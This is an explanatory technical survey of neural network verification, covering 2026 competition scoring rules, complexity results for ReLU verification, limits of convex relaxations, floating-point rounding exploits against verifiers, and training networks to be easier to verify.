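A new rule changed how the organizers check counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample that missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance. For example, if a network computes y = |x| for x in [−1, 1], the property y ≤ 1 is true, but x = 1.00001 lies just outside the allowed range and gives an output above 1. Under the old rule, one tool could prove the property, another could submit this input as a counterexample, and both would be counted as correct.

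Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the precondition exactly. The organizers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the organizers do not penalize other tools that answered UNSAT. Borderline cases can still depend on rounding in ONNX Runtime.

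A tool that wrongly claims to have proved a property is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and answers UNSAT if these stay within the limits. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 UNSAT answers and penalized it for only two errors in total. It got full marks on one benchmark about steering aircraft on the ground. NNV and n2v also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organizers want eventually to require checkable proofs for UNSAT answers, like those that Marabou and PICID produce.

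### Transformers and language models

The least certain result in the competition is ACT's on vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on attention. ACT answered UNSAT to all 200 queries, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved only 123 of the properties and Vibecheck 111. ACT did far worse on other image classifiers, deciding 25 percent of the CIFAR-100 queries compared with alpha-beta-CROWN's 80 percent. It also made ten errors elsewhere.

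Some of ACT's 200 answers may therefore be wrong. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The scoring counted ACT's answers as correct, which accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points by which alpha-beta-CROWN fell short of a perfect score.

These transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to that version, but only to the attention in its first two layers, not to the text the model produces.

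Even there, the bounds soon become loose. In the second layer, with inputs that could move by 0.001, the method certified a share of cases 70 percentage points below the share in which sampling and attacks found no violation. Halving the distance reduced the gap to 50 points. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, two of whom develop NeuralSAT, are also working towards verifying large GPT models, in *ZonoGPT* (September 2026).

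## Why the cost grows so fast with network size

In the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN proved properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left many queries unresolved on transformers with at most 76,000. The computation a proof needs therefore depends less on the number of parameters than on how many cases the verifier has to separate, how loose its bounds are, and how hard each bound is to compute.

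### A logic puzzle inside a network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating a logic puzzle called *3-SAT* into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The puzzle is to find values that make every clause true. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such formula in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

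In the translation, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network has one input x for each variable, and computes the variable's negation as 1 − x. If the three terms of a clause have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

A clause's value y is 0 if all three of its terms are 0, and 1 if one of them is 1. If two or three are 1, their sum exceeds 1, but the ReLU outputs 0, which keeps y at 1. The network adds up the values of all n clauses, and the verifier searches for an input that makes the total n. Such an input satisfies every clause, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

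This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a verifier also accepts all real numbers in between. To keep each input x within a small ε of 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues added a part that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) points out that this requirement excludes nothing, because the result is 0 for every x between ε and 1 − ε. The proof therefore fails. If every input is 0.5, every term is 0.5, every clause adds up to 1.5 and every y is 1, so the network has a counterexample even when the formula has no solution.

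Sälzer and Lange fixed the error by using two ReLUs to compute |x − 0.5| − 0.5 and requiring the result to be 0, which leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues fixed it slightly differently in a longer version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the other half of the proof. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as evidence, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they had not shown that a short counterexample always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the phases of the ReLUs, which take one bit each, and a linear program can check whether any input fits them. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, supplies the missing limit on the counterexample's length and extends the result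 to every piecewise linear activation function.

The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, say 20, a verifier can solve one linear program for each of the 2²⁰ phase combinations, and the total time is polynomial in everything else, including the number of inputs and weights.

NP-completeness also makes proofs harder to check than counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If every true property had a proof as easy to check, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most experts doubt. The exponential growth of Marabou's proof trees is therefore probably unavoidable on some networks, whatever method produces the proof.

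### Few layers, few weights, few inputs

Restricting the network does not help much. Sälzer and Lange fit the whole puzzle into one hidden layer with one output:

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 0.5| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the sum of the three terms in clause j. With n variables, the query asks whether y can equal n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second subtracts 1 for every clause that is then false. The network needs only two ReLUs per variable and one per clause. Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

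These networks still need an input for every variable, so they don't show whether networks with few inputs are easier to verify. Each combination of phases that some input produces gives one linear piece of the network's function. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, the number of pieces is at most about n^(hd). For one hidden layer of 50 neurons, this bound is about 300 million pieces with five inputs and 10¹⁷ with ten. A verifier could list all the pieces and solve a linear program for each.

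Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible for networks in general. Their proof assumes the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a widely held conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n in the running time must then grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Even approximating the network's maximum to within some constant factor is NP-hard.

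Froese and colleagues proved that, when depth is unlimited, deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard even if the network has only one input. Depth lets a few ReLUs produce many linear pieces. Two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, since 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Stacking ten such layers gives a zigzag of 1,024 pieces from only 20 ReLUs.

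### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems show that some networks of each kind are hard to verify, but their proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. The theorems don't establish how often training produces a hard network. The formula n^(hd) allows about 10⁵¹ pieces for an ACAS Xu network, yet three tools in the 2026 competition settled every ACAS Xu query in under two minutes.

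The simplex method takes exponential time on some linear programs, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes its expected time polynomial. This suggested that hard cases of verification might also be rare. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that the simplex result does not carry over to exact verification. The proof uses networks built from logical formulas, with four ReLUs per clause. Each network's largest output is exactly (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice of values leaves false.

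It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the network's largest outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30, and the threshold in the property lies halfway between them. Adding random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight shifts the output by an amount that also grows with m, but the probability that this changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), or 0.03 percent for 64 clauses. A complete verifier that was fast on average over such noise would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

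The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every starting network, and a starting network can still encode a puzzle. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that trained networks are usually hard.

Verification becomes harder if the weights can vary, for example because of hardware faults. A network without activation functions is easy to verify when its weights are fixed, because the problem is linear. If the weights are uncertain, the layers multiply unknown numbers together, and the problem becomes a system of polynomials. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations has a real solution, however tight the tolerance on the weights.

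### Unstable ReLUs

The number of unstable ReLUs is usually the best predictor of the length of the search on trained networks, because the verifier never has to split on the others. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable. The first network has up to 2¹⁰⁰ phase combinations, compared with up to 2²⁰⁰ for the second.

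The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the input region as well as the network. Take a ReLU in the first hidden layer that receives z₀ at the centre of a box. If every input can move by up to ε, the ReLU's input can move by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The ReLU is therefore unstable if

|z₀| < ε‖w‖₁.

For a digit image with 784 pixels and weights of average absolute value 0.02, ‖w‖₁ is about 16. A first-layer ReLU is then unstable only if its input at the centre lies within 0.16 of zero for ε = 0.01, or within 1.6 for ε = 0.1. The effect is larger in later layers because their input ranges are already wider.

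This growth helps explain why the Reluplex robustness proofs slowed so sharply at larger distances. But the number of unstable ReLUs does not perfectly predict difficulty, since the hardest network for Tjeng and colleagues to verify had far fewer of them than their largest network.

### How looseness builds up

Bounds also affect the number of splits, because a verifier must treat a ReLU as unstable unless its bounds prove it stable. In digit classifiers tested by Xiao and colleagues, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer by 128.5 percent. A version that cancels matching terms from earlier layers overestimated it by at most 36.8 percent in that layer and by less than 0.4 percent in the first two.

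The triangle relaxation also gets looser with depth. Consider a network that copies its input from layer to layer with pairs of ReLUs, using

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x in [−1, 1], both ReLUs are unstable. The network only copies its input, so at x = 0 every layer's true value is 0. The triangles, however, allow the first ReLU to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0, so the value after one layer can be 0.5. The triangles in the next two layers allow 0.75 and then 0.875. As layers are added, the largest output they allow at x = 0 approaches 1, the largest value in the range.

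In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Hadi Salman and colleagues tested whether choosing better lines or solving the linear program exactly would avoid this problem. They computed the best bounds available to any method that relaxes each neuron separately. For ReLUs, this means using the full triangle for every neuron and solving linear programs for all the ranges. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Each figure is a share of test images that the network mislabels or for which a counterexample exists.

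| Training and allowed change per pixel | Found by an attack | MILP solver, one hour per image | Best separate relaxation, upper limit | Fast bounds, upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| on counterexamples, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| to minimize a computed bound, 0.1 | 13.4% | exactly 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

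For the second network, the true share is at most 34.4 percent, but the best separate relaxation cannot show that it is below 61.6 percent. Replacing the fast bounds with the best ones closes only a small part of the gap. Salman and colleagues also found that, on digit networks with ordinary training or training on counterexamples, the distance at which an attack finds a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the distance within which the relaxation guarantees the right label.

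The limit applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately, using only the range of its input. A fast verifier that uses the tighter relaxation from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* proved more than the best method within the limit could. Multi-neuron relaxations, such as the cutting planes in GCP-CROWN, instead constrain several ReLUs together.

Even multi-neuron relaxations cannot always give exact bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example with two hidden values, u₁ and u₂. One input produces (2, 0) and another produces (0, 2). A convex relaxation must also allow their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at every point the network can reach but 0 at (1, 1). The relaxation's lower bound is therefore too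 low, however many neurons in a layer it treats together.

Mao and colleagues extended the result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of layers, and to sigmoid networks. They also found that splitting the input region restores completeness, as does rewriting the network with extra ReLUs so that it computes the same function in a form the relaxation can bound exactly. Both methods add computation, and multi-neuron relaxations already take much longer to solve.

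### The cost of each bound

The method of Salman and colleagues, like Planet, needed two linear programs for every neuron. Programs for the same layer can run at the same time, but only after the ranges for the previous layer have been computed. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 nodes and more than 22 years of processor time, and the comparison of distances covered only ten images per dataset. A single program also becomes slow on larger networks. One of Ehlers's took more than 30 minutes on LeNet.

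Bound propagation avoids solving linear programs, but its running time still grows faster than the network. Doubling the width of every layer makes CROWN take eight times as long, and doubling both width and depth makes it take 32 times as long. Branch and bound repeats much of this computation for every subproblem.

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. To express a neuron's bound in terms of the network's inputs, it needs one coefficient per input. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, and its second layer has 3.2 million neurons, so storing the coefficients for that layer would take 1.9 terabytes at four bytes each. The graphics processor that most teams used in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* has 24 gigabytes of memory.

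Most of that table would be zeros, because each neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on only a few pixels. The last convolutional layers have only about 100,000 neurons each, but those neurons depend on most of the image, so one such layer would still need about 60 gigabytes. A verifier can skip stable neurons and handle the rest in batches, which saves memory but takes longer. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem during training, and had to use plain interval arithmetic for their larger networks because the tighter version took too much memory.

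### When rounding breaks a proof

Larger networks also do more arithmetic, so rounding errors can build up further. Adding 784 numbers in single precision can cause an error of up to about 0.00005 times the sum of their absolute values, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of terms. Actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but a sound proof has to allow for the worst case.

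Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find inputs for which these errors matter. Their main target was MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, and they left the trained network unchanged:

1. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove local robustness around it. Lowering the brightness by another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail.
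2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in the allowed neighbourhood that came closest to getting a wrong label.
3. They changed small patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and kept changes that brought the computed scores closer to a wrong label.

The running network mislabels the resulting image, which is within the allowed distance, although MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. The tiny changes in the last step barely affect the exact scores, but they change how the computer rounds. Jia and Rinard tested several versions of the same network, which ran convolutions with different routines on CPUs and GPUs. They had to search for counterexamples to each version separately because each rounds differently.

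All these examples start from an image dimmed until it is only just robust, which a user would rarely meet by chance. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples within the certified distance of unaltered test images. Jia and Rinard also designed networks that make CROWN give wrong results, which matters if someone uses a verifier to vet a stranger's network.

A checkable proof, such as those PICID has produced since 2025, removes errors caused by the verifier's own rounding. But the proof applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, so it does not rule out the failures that Jia and Rinard found. To rule them out, the proof must also cover rounding in the network. If rounding can change the difference between two scores by at most 0.001, the verifier can require the exact difference to stay above 0.001.

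A valid limit of this kind is hard to find when the order of operations can vary between computers. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees take significantly more computation for the deployed network than for the exact one. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) pursues such guarantees with Lipschitz constants, which Zakrzewski had used for the fuel gauge. Jia and Rinard also suggest networks that compute only with whole numbers, which avoids these rounding differences. The verifier then has to check the whole-number network, because a proof for the original does not apply to it.

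### Tasks without a formula

Some properties cannot be verified because nobody can state them formally. An engineer can use distances, angles and speeds to define when an aircraft must turn, but there is no formula for whether a picture shows a pedestrian, a cat or a handwritten 2.

The usual substitute is to prove local robustness around photographs that people have labelled. Proofs for 10,000 photographs cover 10,000 small boxes of images, and the camera's next image of a pedestrian will almost certainly lie outside all of them. A faster verifier could handle larger boxes, but the property would be false for any box that contained both pedestrians and empty roads.

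In principle, a network placed in front of the classifier, like the one that shears digits in the 2026 competition, could generate pictures of pedestrians, and the verifier could check that the classifier recognizes all of them. But there would still be no formula for whether the generated pictures include every real pedestrian. The largest networks mostly work with images or language, where this problem is worst, so faster algorithms alone would not make their behaviour provable.

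### Training networks to be easier to verify

The most successful way to reduce the computation needed for verification has been to change the network. Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of non-zero weights, which makes the linear programs smaller, and trained ReLUs to be stable.

For stability, they add a penalty to the training objective for every ReLU. If its input lies between l and u for the allowed changes to a training image, the penalty is

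−tanh(1 + lu).

When l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, lu is positive and the penalty is close to −1. When they have opposite signs, lu is negative and the penalty rises towards 1. For l = 1 and u = 3 it is −0.999, and for l = −1 and u = 3 it is 0.964. Training lowers the total penalty by moving the ranges away from zero or making them narrower. The area of Planet's triangle is −lu/2, so the penalty is also lower when the relaxation is tighter.

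A count of unstable ReLUs cannot serve as the training penalty, because it does not change when a weight moves slightly and so gives training no gradient. Interval arithmetic supplies l and u, the lower and upper bounds on each ReLU's input. It may class a stable ReLU as unstable but never the reverse, so the penalty covers every unstable ReLU.

The table shows the effect of each step on a digit classifier when each pixel can change by up to 0.1. Each row includes the steps from the rows above.

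| Training | Accuracy | Proved robust | Average solving time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on counterexamples | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| with a penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 |
| with the smallest weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 |
| with ReLUs removed if they rarely change phase | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 |
| with the stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 |

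The time limit was an hour per image for the first network and two minutes for the others, so the improvement is larger than the percentages show. Most of it comes from having fewer weights. The stability penalty then makes the solver 13 times as fast and lowers accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. A stronger penalty left 84 percent fewer unstable ReLUs than no penalty and made verification 65 times as fast, but it lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

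The stability penalty lowers accuracy much more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09 to 20.27 percent but lowered accuracy from 50.69 to 40.45 percent. The share that withstood an attack also fell, from 31.28 to 26.78 percent. The network trained with the penalty may therefore be less robust than the one trained without it, even though the verifier can prove robustness for more images.

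The stability penalty helped larger networks less. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, the verifier proved only 59.60 percent of images robust on a larger network trained with the penalty, compared with 80.68 percent on a smaller one, even though the larger network withstood attacks on slightly more images (93.25 percent versus 92.05 percent).

Training a network against a computed bound can make it easier to verify but less accurate. One of the digit networks that Salman and colleagues tested was trained this way for changes of up to 0.4. The best separate relaxation was almost exact on this network. It gave 83.62 percent as the share of images that were mislabelled or vulnerable, and the true figure was 83.17 percent. But the network mislabelled 68 percent of the images even without any change. Newer training methods lose less accuracy, though the networks trained for verification in the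 2026 competition still labelled fewer than 60 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly at 8/255.

### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases in order of date. "Complete" and "sound" ignore rounding errors.

| Case | Activation | Size | Property | Guarantee | Limiting factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fuel gauge, Zakrzewski, 2001 | sigmoid | about 10 hidden neurons | output range and distance from a table | sound | grid points multiply with each input |
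| robot arm, Pulina and Tacchella, 2010 | sigmoid | 3 hidden neurons | output range for all allowed joint angles | sound, incomplete | combinations of boxes multiply with each neuron |
| cart and pole, Scheibler and colleagues, 2015 | sigmoid | 26 nodes | no bad state after a fixed number of steps | sound for the simulated motion, incomplete | wide intervals when working backward |
| street signs on VGG16, Huang and colleagues, 2016 | ReLU | 138 million parameters | same label near one image | real counterexamples, but no proof of safety | points left unchecked |
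| ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues, 2017 | ReLU | 300 ReLUs | correct advisory in a region | sound and complete | number of splits |
| digits, Ehlers, 2017 | ReLU and max-pooling | 66 units with phases | noise never turns one 3 into a 4 | sound and complete | time per linear program |
| Mountain Car, Verisig, 2018 | sigmoid | 32 hidden neurons | at least 90 points from a range of starts | sound, incomplete | approximation error over many steps |
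| photographs, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019 | ReLU | 107,496 ReLUs | local robustness | sound and complete | unstable ReLUs; relies on special training |
| photographs, Shi and colleagues, 2024 | sigmoid | up to 2,000 hidden neurons | local robustness | sound, incomplete | loose lines around each curve |
| VGG-16, 2026 competition | ReLU | 138 million parameters | local robustness | all 18 properties proved | small changes to single photographs |
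| vision transformers, 2026 competition | several, with attention | up to 76,000 parameters | local robustness | 123 of 200 properties proved by alpha-beta-CROWN | loose bounds |
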